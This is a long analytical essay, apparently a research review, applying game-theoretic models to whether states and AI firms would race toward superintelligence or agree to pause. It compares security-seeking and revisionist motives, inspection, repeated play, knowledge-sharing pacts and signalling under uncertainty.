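The post was partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued on social media that a pause could not work unless the risk of disaster was "well north of 50%". Papenhausen answers that 10 per cent is enough for anyone who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more, so Papenhausen infers that, by the AI companies' own estimates, an agreement with China is possible. That follows only if China also thinks disaster is at least nine times as bad as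 winning is good. The hypothetical revisionist values victory as much as it dreads disaster, so for such a player Ash's figure is nearly right. But this is because of what the revisionist hopes to gain, whereas Ash was worried about what the loser would suffer.

Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that although companies say they are racing and are visibly moving fast, this does not prove that speed is in their interest. Similarly, in Papenhausen's model, two states that would both prefer to stop can end up racing.

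### When the race is better than the status quo

Deadlock begins where an open race becomes worth more than 0. Setting (1 − p)(V + L)/2 + pD above 0 gives

p < (V + L)/(V + L + 2|D|),

which is possible only if V is greater than |L|. By assuming that the winner gains exactly what the loser loses, Papenhausen rules this out. A footnote says that Deadlock can appear if losing is less bad than winning is good, but that "nothing much interesting happens" when the assumption changes. That is true of the boundary for restraint. For anyone seeking a treaty with a revisionist, though, Deadlock matters a great deal.

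| Two identical players | Mutual restraint is stable if p is at least | Deadlock if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| Security seekers | 4.8% | never |
| Very fearful security seekers | 4.8% | never |
| Revisionists (V = 20, L = −10, D = −20) | 50% | 20% |
| Wolves (V = 20, L = −1, D = −2) | 91% | 83% |

Papenhausen's post does not discuss revisionists, so the figures for these players are an application of the model and not a published result.

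Deadlock can arise even when no competitor wants conquest. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both choose unsafe development get 2 each per round, while two who both choose safety get 1 each. If only one chooses safety, that player gets 0.6 and the unsafe player gets 2.4. Each round on its own is therefore a Deadlock. Over the whole game, players do better under mutual safety only if the risk that unsafe players accumulate can exceed about 13 per cent.

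The boundary for restraint, V/(V + |D|), is how bad the status quo is on the scale used for enmity, where a win is 0 and a disaster is 1. A state that races alone gives up the status quo for a gamble with probability p of disaster, so it should refuse if p is at least V/(V + |D|). The status quo is halfway between victory and disaster for the revisionist, but almost as good as victory for both kinds of security seeker.

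This number plays no role in models where somebody always wins. Those models predict the same safety choices for the revisionist and the very fearful security seeker, because both have an enmity of 0.75. When the status quo is available, the two behave alike only if p is below 4.8 per cent, where neither will hold back, or above 50 per cent, where both can. Between those figures, only a pair of very fearful security seekers has an equilibrium without a race.

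### How much trust, and in whom

Fear still matters to a security seeker because it determines how bad misplaced trust would be. At p = 10 per cent, an ordinary security seeker must still be 82 per cent sure of its rival, and a very fearful one must be 87 per cent sure.

Katzke and Futerman say that the required trust falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. This is correct when the gap widens because disaster would be worse, but can be wrong when it widens because defeat would be worse. The very fearful pair, for example, has a wider gap than the ordinary pair (8.19 against 6.05) but needs more trust.

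Trust does not help when one player is a revisionist and the risk is below 50 per cent. Suppose that each state knows the other's motives and that p is 30 per cent. The security seeker would hold back if its rival were also a security seeker, but it knows that the revisionist will race. It races too, because racing gives it −9.15 and holding back would give it −13. The revisionist gets −2.5. Both would have preferred the status quo, but better communication would not have prevented the race, because the security seeker is already right about its rival. When the risk is below 20 per cent, the revisionist gains from the open race and only the security seeker would have preferred the status quo.

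So when two competitors have different motives, the higher of their two boundaries applies. A treaty that would suit nine powers content with the status quo could fail because of a tenth that is not, if the tenth had a realistic chance of building the AI.

### What inspection can do

Katzke and Futerman distinguish commitment, which changes a state's payoffs, from verification, which changes only what the state knows. They argue that a state under inspection has no reason to cheat, because its rival would notice and start racing too, so the cheater would not get an uncontested race.

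This argument partly works for revisionists. If the rival can detect a violation and catch up before anyone wins, the revisionist must compare the status quo with an open race, which is less attractive than racing alone. The value of p below which it abandons restraint therefore falls from 50 per cent to 20 per cent, where Deadlock begins. Below 20 per cent, it would start the race even with inspectors watching. Security seekers have no such threshold, because even at p = 2 per cent, when each would like to race alone, neither wants the open race that would follow.

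A revisionist below its limit also needs a penalty or a reward to keep it in the agreement. At p = 10 per cent, the penalty for breaking the agreement would have to exceed 2.5 if the rival could respond in time and 16 if it could not. Katzke and Futerman expect enforcement to be largely unnecessary, because the danger of war would deter leaders once they understood it. That may be true of states that want only to survive.

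Katzke and Futerman are also fairly hopeful that inspection is feasible. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance often reveal enough to threaten a state's security. Katzke and Futerman draw on this argument but think a superintelligence project should be an easier case, because it would need enormous data centres that rivals could see from outside and that states could keep separate from ordinary military and civilian AI. They acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could remove this advantage.

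### Remedies that work on one motive

The next table applies the changes considered earlier for racing teams to states that can also decline to race. For security seekers, it shows the trust each needs at p = 10 per cent. For revisionists, it shows the lowest risks at which restraint is stable without and with inspection.

| Change | Security seekers | Very fearful security seekers | Revisionists, no inspection | Revisionists, prompt inspection |
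|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 87% | 50% | 20% |
| Winning is worth half as much | 75% | 82% | 33% | 0% |
| A rival's win is 5 points less bad | 71% | 81% | 50% | 27% |
| A disaster is twice as bad | 61% | 70% | 33% | 11% |

Making defeat easier to bear helps both kinds of security seeker trust each other. Without inspection, it does nothing for revisionists. With inspection, it makes them less willing to hold back, because losing an open race would hurt them less. In the models where somebody always wins, this made revisionists somewhat more careful. Friendlier relations could therefore lead ambitious states to race more safely but make them less willing to stop.

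Halving the prize, by contrast, makes little difference to the security seekers, who hardly wanted it. But it eliminates Deadlock for the revisionists, because their gain from winning is then no larger than their loss from losing.

### Disagreement about the danger

All these figures assume that the two states agree on p. But a state's restraint depends on the risk it attributes to its own AI, and states may be too confident. A security seeker that puts its own risk at 4 per cent and its rival's at 30 per cent is below its boundary of 4.8 per cent, so it would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. If each state believes this about itself and its rival, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, although neither wants to change the status quo and at least one must be wrong.

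Tan cites Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI as leaders of AI companies who have justified going faster partly by saying that their own organisations would handle the technology more safely than others. From outside, such confidence looks much like ambition. It calls for a different response because evidence about the danger could change a confident security seeker's mind but would not reduce what a revisionist stands to gain by winning. Roussel and colleagues treat the cost of a disaster as an objective quantity in their moratorium model, and they say future models should include differing beliefs about it.

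The assumption that p is the same for one racer as for two may also make restraint look more stable than it is. A state whose rival has stopped can take its time. If two racers ran a 10 per cent risk but a lone racer could reduce it to 4 per cent, even an ordinary security seeker would be tempted to build alone. Better safety techniques can therefore make an agreement harder to sustain, although they make the race less deadly if it happens.

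### What the first AI prevents

Papenhausen assumes that the first superintelligence can prevent or defeat any later one, so that only the winner's mistakes matter. If the loser's AI can also cause a disaster, joining a race adds to the danger.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) compares risks that add up across players with risks that do not, in a game where two players decide whether to let AI systems improve themselves. When the risks add up, self-improvement is beneficial at a risk level of r = 1/4, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma at r = 3/4, and at r = 3/2 self-improvement harms even a player who does it alone. When the risks do not add up, the game at r = 3/2 is a Stag Hunt. Whether a player who fears the risk follows its rival can therefore depend on whether following adds to the danger.

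The same change to Papenhausen's model has an awkward consequence. Suppose that each of two racing states' AIs has an independent chance p of causing the disaster. A state facing a rival that races should then join in only if

p/(1 − p) < e/(2(1 − e)),

where e is enmity. Whether to follow a rival into a race depends on enmity alone, and whether to start one still depends on the badness of the status quo. An ordinary security seeker stops following at about 35 per cent, and the revisionist and the very fearful security seeker both stop at 60 per cent. Above 35 per cent, two ordinary security seekers will hold back whatever they expect of each other, a possibility that Papenhausen raises in the comments under the post.

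But when the risk is between 35 and 50 per cent, an ordinary security seeker facing a revisionist stands aside while the revisionist races alone. The world is safer than if both had raced, but the revisionist gets the uncontested race it most wanted. A very fearful security seeker would still race, so fear gives it one advantage in dealing with a revisionist. Two revisionists benefit less from the added danger. Their Deadlock disappears at a risk of about 11 per cent instead of 20, but restraint without inspection still requires a risk of 50 per cent, because a state that races alone faces no danger from a second AI.

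Winning may also bring less power than the race models assume. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (*Against racing to AGI*, 2025) doubt that the first state to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every mental task, could dominate the rest. A rival only slightly behind might be able to resist. Rivals could steal the leader's AI models, which current security cannot prevent, or sabotage its data centres.

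Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They lower mutual racing to 1 to reflect the risk of catastrophe and racing alone to 3 to reflect doubts about domination, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. That conclusion is fragile because racing alone is now worth the same as mutual restraint, while racing is still better if the rival races. A state should therefore race unless it is completely certain that its rival will hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that cooperation would bring further benefits and that extinction may be much worse than a rival's domination. Either would shift the balance towards restraint, but a revisionist's ambition would shift it back towards racing.

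Doubt about domination should nevertheless weaken a revisionist's motive. If victory brings dominance with probability d and otherwise leaves the status quo in place, V and L both shrink in proportion to d. When d is one half, the level of risk at which the revisionist holds back falls from 50 to 33 per cent, and the trust that an ordinary security seeker needs at p = 10 per cent falls from 82 to 61 per cent. At the same 10 per cent risk, the revisionist would hold back without inspection only if it put the chance of dominance at one in nine or less.

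### How good the status quo is

Setting the status quo at 0 is a convention, but it hides that two states can value the same world differently. If a security seeker comes to value the status quo one point less, its boundary rises by 1/21, or 4.8 percentage points. The humiliated state in the earlier example, which values the status quo five points less, has a boundary of 29 per cent.

Conversely, each one-point improvement in the revisionist's life without AI lowers its boundary by 2.5 percentage points. To bring the boundary down from 50 to 10 per cent, others would have to offer it 16 points, four-fifths of what it expects from victory. A jackal might accept such a settlement, if others were able to offer it, but a wolf would by definition still want the rest.

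Mutual restraint could also be worth more than the status quo. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, argues that shared investments in safety become more valuable as more developers take part, and that well-designed arrangements could make cooperation the better choice whatever the others do. If a state would lose these benefits by leaving the agreement, they lower its boundary just as a better status quo would.

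The status quo is worse for some individuals than for their countries. A commenter on Papenhausen's post observed that rapid progress could decide whether a particular leader dies of old age or lives almost indefinitely. Papenhausen replied that government leaders do not seem to be thinking about this, but that the heads of AI companies might be. An old ruler who did think about it would be a revisionist, because the status quo for them is death from old age, and their boundary would be well above the state's.

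### The revisionist would die too

The most natural objection is that a state can't benefit from conquest if everyone is dead. Katzke and Futerman quote the political scientist Nathan Sears, who argues that a threat to humanity is necessarily a threat to every state. They agree, but reply that a state may still accept some risk to humanity to avoid a more likely threat to itself. The same reasoning applies to a state that accepts the risk for gain. In the example, a disaster harms the revisionist as much as the security seeker, but at p = 10 per cent the revisionist weighs an expected loss of 2 against an expected gain of 18.

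The objection succeeds if a disaster is bad enough compared with any possible victory. For the revisionist to hold back without inspection, a disaster would have to be 9 times as bad as victory is good when p is 10 per cent, and 99 times as bad when p is 1 per cent. Papenhausen thinks such ratios are reasonable, because a disaster would mean losing control of the future and probably extinction. The commenter who raised old age also suggested that winning could matter as much as extinction or more, since the winner would shape the whole future by its own values. But the commenter doubted that real decision-makers reason that way.

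The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view of victory when discussing the fear that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis", he said, than to risk ending humanity. Someone with his priorities would not start a race for gain if the risk were serious. But if Germany had been building the same bomb with the same risk, American restraint would have protected humanity only if the German leadership had shared those priorities.

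## Races that unfold over time: leaders, laggards and gains along the way

A state that chooses only once cannot respond to what its rival does. In a real race, governments can watch each other for years, change speed, and profit from each advance long before anyone finishes. When states can respond to each other, the threat of an open race can restrain even a revisionist state, as with inspection. Profits along the way can remove this restraint, because a state that gains from racing has little reason to fear a race.

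### A race that somebody must win

Abraham and colleagues, at the American research organisation RAND, begin with a single choice. Two countries each pick a normal pace of development or an accelerated one that pays less attention to risk, and exactly one of them will build AGI. The first to do so gets A and the other gets B. Countries that make the same choice are equally likely to be first, but one that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has only a chance x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war. With restraint meaning the normal pace, one country's payoffs are:

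| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | (A + B)/2 | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Race | (1 − x)A + xB − c | (A + B)/2 − c |

Fear is (0.5 − x)(A − B), and greed is fear minus c. The countries are in a Prisoner's Dilemma if fear is greater than c, and in a Stag Hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, if it is smaller.

Deadlock is impossible here, however ambitious the countries are, because mutual racing gives each the same payoff as mutual restraint minus c, which is positive. Even two would-be conquerors would prefer mutual restraint, since it offers the same even chance of victory without the danger.

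Abraham and colleagues do not discuss revisionists, so the results for them here are derived from the model. Only the gap between A and B matters. It corresponds to V − L, which is 11 for the ordinary security seeker, 15.75 for the very fearful one and 30 for the revisionist. The last two have the same enmity and so took the same risks in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, but here the revisionist is much keener to race. This is because c is a fixed amount, whereas in the older model a team lost more in a disaster if victory was worth more to it. A security seeker would have to value a rival's win at −29, well below a disaster at −20, to race as readily as this revisionist.

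The RAND model has no leader or laggard, but they are easy to add. Suppose that the leader would win 80 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice, and that racing while its rival holds back triples a state's odds of winning, as it does for evenly matched states when x is 0.25. The table shows how large c must be before each state will hold back if its rival also does.

| | Level with its rival | Leader | Laggard |
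|---|---|---|---|
| Security seeker | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Very fearful security seeker | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Revisionist | 7.5 | 3.7 | 6.9 |

A revisionist leader is easier to restrain than a revisionist laggard because it will probably win anyway. When c is 5, the leader would hold back if the laggard did, but the laggard races. Both sides then bear c whatever the leader does, so the leader races too.

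### The threat of a permanent race

Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Call the chance that it arrives in any given round k. (They use p for the chance that it does not, but p here already means the risk of disaster.) Under a strategy known as a *grim trigger*, both countries hold back until one of them races, and after that both race permanently. A cheat therefore gets only one round of racing alone. If the countries earn nothing along the way, restraint can last as long as

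k(0.5 − x)(A − B) < c.

The threat reduces the temptation to a fraction k, where k is the chance that AGI arrives within one round, the time it takes to notice a violation and respond. When x is 0.25 and c is 3, two level revisionists who choose only once are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and so are two very fearful security seekers. With the grim trigger, the revisionists can sustain restraint if k is below 40 per cent, and the security seekers can if it is below 76 per cent.

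As AGI gets closer, k probably rises, but Abraham and colleagues keep it constant and suggest that future work should let it vary. Suppose that two revisionists both know when k will pass 40 per cent. From then on both will race regardless of what happened earlier, so neither loses any later cooperation by cheating in the round before. Both therefore race in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists have long known that cooperation breaks down in this way when players repeat a Prisoner's Dilemma a known number of times. Two ordinary security seekers avoid the problem because, at this cost, neither wants to race alone even once. An agreement that includes a revisionist may depend on nobody knowing exactly how close AGI is.

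*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives another reason an agreement may not last. During a pause, countries keep adding computer chips, so a country that cheats can advance faster the longer the pause has lasted. In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind and would at first need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because much of its earlier progress came from copying. After two years of the pause, it would need less than six months. In month 19, the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, and the monitoring needed to deter cheating begins to cost more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 32, and doubling it prevents any agreement. By comparison, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause.

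These figures depend on assumed national payoffs, and Gan does not vary the players' motives. But a revisionist would gain more from a successful breakout, so deterring a revisionist would take more monitoring and the agreement would expire sooner.

### When racing pays along the way

The full RAND model also gives each country a return in every round that passes without AGI. Let this be C if both hold back, M if both race and F if the country races alone. On average, N = (1 − k)/k rounds pass before AGI arrives, which is nine if k is 10 per cent. If each country has to choose one pace and keep to it, restraint is stable when

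(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c < N(C − F).

Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier when AGI is far off, provided that mutual restraint pays better along the way than mutual racing. They do not pursue the opposite case, but their payoffs imply that both countries prefer the race whenever

N(M − C) > c.

This is Deadlock, which the single-choice game ruled out. With c at 3 and N at 9, it arises if mutual racing yields only a third of a point more per round than mutual restraint. The grim trigger then fails because its punishment, mutual racing, is something both countries want. A distant finish now makes matters worse, since it gives them more rounds of gains before the danger arrives.

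Whether revisionists end up in Deadlock therefore depends on whose territory or influence they want. If two revisionists want only each other's, their gains largely cancel out when both race. Such ambitions raise F but not M, and a threat can still restrain them. If each instead uses advanced military AI to dominate smaller neighbours, both can gain from the race at other countries' expense. Companies that earn more with every new model could be in the same position without any political ambition.

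Fudenberg and Koh assign separate values to a player's own progress and its rival's, which separates ambition from fear. A year of development at full speed raises a firm's own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. Safety research advances at a fraction g of full speed. Whenever the most advanced AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster is possible, and in the simplest version of the model the annual risk is constant. Permanent *pacing*, in which both firms develop only as fast as safety research allows, is an equilibrium only if that risk is at least (1 − g)(α − β). Mutual racing is also an equilibrium unless the risk is above (1 − g)α.

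The table applies these formulas with g at one half, assuming that firms discount the future enough to keep their total profits finite.

| | Pacing can last if the annual risk is at least | Racing is an equilibrium if the risk is at most |
|---|---|---|
| α = 20%, β = 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Own progress is worth more (α = 30%) | 10% | 15% |
| A rival's progress hurts more (β = 15%) | 2.5% | 10% |

Ambition makes racing more likely on both measures. Being more vulnerable to a rival's progress makes pacing easier to sustain and has no effect on whether firms can get stuck in a race. A rival's progress does the same proportional damage whether or not the firm keeps up, so fear gives the firm a reason to want an agreement but no reason to race. In a contest for a single prize, by contrast, a player can protect itself by finishing first. Fear and greed would therefore both drive a real race if it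 is closer to a contest in which winning prevents the rival from winning, while greed would be the main motive if AI brings steady advantages to whoever has it.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms with different payoffs. As long as the risk never gets too high, permanent pacing is possible if and only if each firm prefers it to a race between the two. The same comparison determined whether inspection could restrain a revisionist in the simple game.

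Under their pacing strategy, the laggard develops at full speed until it catches up, while the leader slows down and lets its advantage disappear. With α at 20 per cent, β at 10 per cent, a risk of 7.5 per cent and a discount rate of 15 per cent, their formulas imply that the leader will do this only if its lead is less than about three years of full-speed work. If α is 22 per cent instead, the limit is less than two years. A revisionist leader may thus accept parity when it is slightly ahead but refuse it when it is well ahead. A revisionist laggard will willingly race to catch up, which is harmless in the model because only the most advanced AI is dangerous, but the leader has to consider whether the laggard will stop once it has caught up.

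The problem is harder if stopping is permanent. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that if two firms see each other's decisions immediately, they will stop no later than the point where the risk outweighs the proportional gain from a little more progress. More ambitious firms would reach that point later. If news of a stop travels slowly, each firm would rather stop second, and if it travels slowly enough, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium.

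### The capable laggard

In the models above, a state that is behind tries to go faster. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), it can instead gamble on technology it does not yet understand. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level after each period. It can wait, or it can deploy any version of the technology up to its current level. The most powerful version available is the most likely to win the race but also the most likely to cause a disaster. A state runs less risk if it uses a simpler version than it could build. A state at level 3, however, has mastered the technology and can win safely. The payoff is 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for a disaster, where e is the level of enmity and is less than 1.

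In this model, the status quo is worth more than losing but less than winning, and it lasts only if no state ever deploys the technology. Any state that masters the technology can guarantee itself a win, so in equilibrium the race always ends in victory or disaster. A revisionist and an equally hostile security seeker therefore behave identically again.

The main finding of *Safety Not Guaranteed* is that the danger of a gap between the states depends on how hostile they are and how capable the laggard is. If enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard waits until it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard has a reasonable chance of winning, it cuts corners, and the shared risk falls when it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this second laggard to a runner who is too far behind to win fairly but close enough to win by cheating.

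An invented example shows how motive affects the laggard's choice. Suppose that knowledge grows slowly and the leader is using a version it understands well, with a 19 per cent chance of winning and a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in each period. The laggard's best version has an 8 per cent chance of winning and a 12 per cent chance of disaster. If the laggard waits, the leader's version will almost certainly end the race. The laggard then loses 95 per cent of the time and both suffer a disaster the other 5 per cent, which is worth −0.95e − 0.05 to the laggard. If the laggard's version ends the race, the laggard wins 40 per cent of the time and causes a disaster 60 per cent of the time, which is worth −0.6. The laggard will therefore deploy its version if e is above about 0.58. An ordinary security seeker, with e at 0.52, waits. A revisionist or a very fearful security seeker, with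 e at 0.75, deploys, even though its version is more likely to cause a disaster than to win.

A revisionist leader has its own reason to hurry, because the laggard may catch up if it waits to master the technology. In one of the draft's examples, a leader with an enmity of 0.3 will wait when the most powerful version is dangerous enough, but one with an enmity of 0.6 keeps deploying a simpler version. Two revisionists would be most dangerous when one was slightly behind, because the laggard would gamble and the leader might take more risks to finish first. People playing the simpler game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also became less careful when they fell behind.

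Stafford and colleagues observe that outsiders might make such a race safer by helping the laggard catch up or the leader pull away, but they warn against treating this as a general recommendation and suggest that reducing enmity may work better. Their warning applies especially when the laggard is revisionist, because helping it catch up would make an accident less likely but would also give the state that most wants to overturn the status quo a better chance of doing so.

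### When safer technology increases the danger

Drivers with better brakes may drive faster because they feel safer. Stafford and colleagues show that this effect, called *risk compensation*, can cancel or even reverse the benefit of safety research. If the most powerful version of a technology becomes somewhat safer, states that had refrained from using it may decide to use it.

In the example with enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent, the laggard can hold off until it catches up. Above 20 per cent, the leader can wait as well, and states that draw level use a simpler version. With the draft's settings, if researchers reduce the risk of the most powerful version from 21 to 16 per cent, the chance that the race eventually ends in disaster rises from about 4 to about 17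 per cent. Further reductions only help, because both states already deploy that version at every attempt. These figures assume that states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium available, so they are close to the best case.

Very hostile states abandon caution earlier and will use the most powerful version even when it is very dangerous, so making it safer cannot tempt them into anything worse. Safety research therefore starts to reduce the total risk sooner among enemies than among states that get on fairly well. In this model, a safety breakthrough would be more certain to help in a race between two revisionists than between two contented states.

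That conclusion holds only because somebody always wins. When states can preserve the status quo, as in the simple game, a safer technology can lead a revisionist to start a race it would otherwise have avoided. It is therefore better to share safety research with a revisionist after it has committed to racing than before.

### Paying for restraint with knowledge

A leader could reward a laggard for dropping out instead of threatening it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, names its proposal for doing this after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons. In the model, research produces useful discoveries, occasional accidents that harm both states, and eventually a "transformative AI" that brings lasting benefit to the winner and lasting harm to the loser.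 Under the proposed deal, the laggard stops its research, and the leader shares an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

*The IAEA Solution* finds that when technological preeminence brings high rewards, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too small nor too large. If the gap is too small, the laggard would rather try to win, and if it is too large, the leader sees little reason to share. High rewards from ordinary discoveries make a race harder to prevent, because they keep even a distant laggard competing and make the leader reluctant to give up its monopoly. If these rewards are high enough, the pact cannot prevent a race at any gap.

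The prize at the end has a less obvious effect. In the draft's main example, winning is worth 1 per period and losing is worth −4, and the pact works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If losing is worth −1 instead, the laggard would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader would always refuse because being overtaken is no longer bad enough to make the pact worthwhile. Combining the two examples shows what would happen if one state had more at stake than the other.

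| | Losing costs the laggard 1 | Losing costs the laggard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Losing costs the leader 1 | No pact | No pact |
| Losing costs the leader 4 | Pact if the gap is 1 or 2 | Pact only if the gap is 2 |

These examples vary the harm from losing, but a larger reward for winning would have almost the same effect. Only the sum of the two matters, apart from a small difference that arises because a race brings transformative AI sooner. A revisionist leader that cares mainly about the final prize might therefore be more willing to share than a contented one, since it has more to lose if the laggard overtakes it. If it also wants to exploit its superiority in the meantime, it gives up more by sharing, and the pact may fail. A revisionist laggard will stop only when it is too far behind to have much hope of winning. Two revisionists can make a deal only when the gap between them is within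 a narrow range, and it may be outside that range when they need a deal.

The pact also does nothing to preserve the status quo. It lets the leader build transformative AI and prevents anyone else from building it, so the laggard must be able to tolerate the leader's victory. A contented laggard might accept this if it expected the leader to be restrained, but the prospect of a revisionist leader would make losing worse and push the laggard back into the race.

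Sharing knowledge with the laggard has one advantage over paying it to stop, because shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its promise. If the leader only paid money, its lead would grow until the laggard was no longer a threat, and the leader could then stop paying. The laggard would foresee this and might refuse the deal.

Stafford and Trager see a precedent in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union at first wanted only to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but countries without them demanded access to civilian nuclear technology in return. Several of those countries could have built a bomb within a decade. Some studies have found that states that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek nuclear weapons, although one of them also found that joining the treaty makes a state less likely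 to start a weapons programme.

The same ambiguity appears when the model lets the laggard do research in secret. The laggard keeps receiving the leader's discoveries, so it never falls further behind if its own work fails, and it may win if that work succeeds. A pact can still hold when accidents would do great harm or transformative AI is a long way off, because secret research is then not worth the expense and danger. A revisionist laggard would find secret research worthwhile under a wider range of conditions, and it would appear to the leader to comply with the pact until an accident exposed it.

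## When nobody knows whether the rival is revisionist

In the models so far, each state knows what its rival wants. Real governments have to guess, and a wrong guess can lead them to race against a rival that would have held back, or to hold back while a revisionist builds the decisive AI alone.

The political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled this problem in two 1997 papers and a book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). Each state in his models knows its own *type* but not its rival's. One type is a security seeker with the payoffs of a Stag Hunt, and the other has the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. A state's *trust* is the probability it assigns to its rival being a security seeker.

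When p is 10 per cent, the hypothetical revisionist races whatever its rival does. An ordinary security seeker holds back only if it is at least 82 per cent sure that its rival will too, so it races if it thinks the chance that the rival is revisionist is above about 18 per cent. For the very fearful security seeker, the limit is about 13 per cent.

Restraint can also fail because of the rival's doubts. A government may be certain that its rival accepts the status quo and still expect it to race, because the rival may suspect the government of being revisionist.

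### How a few committed racers can start a general race

Suppose that 15 per cent of possible rivals are revisionists, 10 per cent are very fearful security seekers and the rest are ordinary security seekers, and that everybody knows these proportions. A 15 per cent chance of meeting a revisionist isn't enough to make the ordinary security seekers race, but it is enough for the very fearful ones. Their racing raises the chance of meeting a racer to 25 per cent, which is enough to make the ordinary ones race too.

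Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) showed that such a chain can start from a tiny number of committed racers. In their model, two countries decide whether to build a new weapon. Building costs a country c, which only it knows. A country gains μ if it alone has the weapon and loses d if only its rival does. A country with c below μ builds regardless of what its rival does. Every other country would prefer that neither side build, but would build if it were sure its rival would.

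Suppose costs range evenly from 0 to 10, with μ at 0.5 and d at 12. Only 5 per cent of countries are committed racers. But a country facing a 5 per cent chance of being left behind will build if its own cost is below about 1.1, so 11 per cent of countries build. Once countries take this into account, 17 per cent build, then 25, then 34, and after five more steps all of them do. Each country can work this out before any of them builds. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if the proportion of countries with costs below c is at least c/d for every cost c, the race is certain, however small μ is.

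When revisionists are rare, this chain doesn't arise in Kydd's model because it has only two types of government, with none in between to pass the fear along. Real governments probably vary more continuously, so the 18 per cent limit is the most doubt that restraint could survive, and the true limit may be much lower.

Countries that would stay unarmed even beside an armed rival can stop the chain, and *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) includes such countries. If d is 9 in the example instead of 12, a tenth of countries are like this, and the chain stops when a third of countries build. An AI race could include such countries if every additional AI brought its own danger. In the earlier version of the race with that feature, an ordinary security seeker refused to follow its rival once the risk passed about 35 per cent.

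### When talk helps

Every country gains if its rival holds back, whatever it plans to do itself. A revisionist therefore has good reason to claim to be peaceful, so neither government can rely on what the other says it wants.

Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless found an equilibrium in which talk almost eliminates the race, provided that committed racers are rare enough. The countries most and least ready to arm both send a conciliatory message, while those in between send an aggressive one. If both messages are conciliatory, peaceful countries hold back and committed racers build. If both are aggressive, neither side builds, because each has shown that it is not a committed racer. If the messages differ, both build.

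The countries in the middle send aggressive messages because they care most about matching their rival's choice, and an aggressive message removes all doubt about what the rival will do. Once these countries have identified themselves, the remaining peaceful countries have only the few committed racers to worry about, so fear stops spreading from country to country.

So conciliatory words are no evidence against the worst motives. Baliga and Sjöström's example of an insincere dove is Hitler, who signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 that he did not intend to respect. Their example of a hawk is Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control agreements with it. By the same logic, the government that speaks most harshly about its AI competitors is not necessarily the most determined to race. But if committed racers are common,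 a security seeker will not hold back, whatever its rival says.

### Signals that a revisionist would not send

A state can reassure a rival that doesn't trust its words by taking actions that would make a revisionist lose more than a security seeker. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. According to Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Kydd expected this because security seekers and revisionists lose equally when a rival exploits them, but only revisionists give up a gain by not exploiting the rival.

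The invented players fit this description when p = 10 per cent. Being exploited is worth −11 to both the revisionist and the ordinary security seeker, but the revisionist gains 16 by racing alone, while the security seeker loses 1.1.

Kydd's game has two rounds, and the first can have lower stakes than the second. For AI, the first round might be a trial agreement on something less valuable than the decisive system. Let its payoffs be those of the main race multiplied by α, and let t be the chance that the rival is a security seeker. If α is very small, a revisionist will fake restraint in the trial so that it can race alone later. It will stop pretending and take what it can at once if

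α ≥ 13.5t/(13.5 + 2.5t).

An ordinary security seeker will risk holding back in the trial if

α ≤ 6.05t/(4.95 − 6.05t).

Between these limits, only security seekers hold back in the trial, and any two that hold back can trust each other in the main race.

| Chance that the rival is revisionist | A revisionist stops faking if α is at least | An ordinary security seeker takes the risk if α is at most | A very fearful one, if α is at most |
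|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 157% | 137% |
| 80% | 19% | 32% | 30% |
| 90% | 10% | 14% | 13% |

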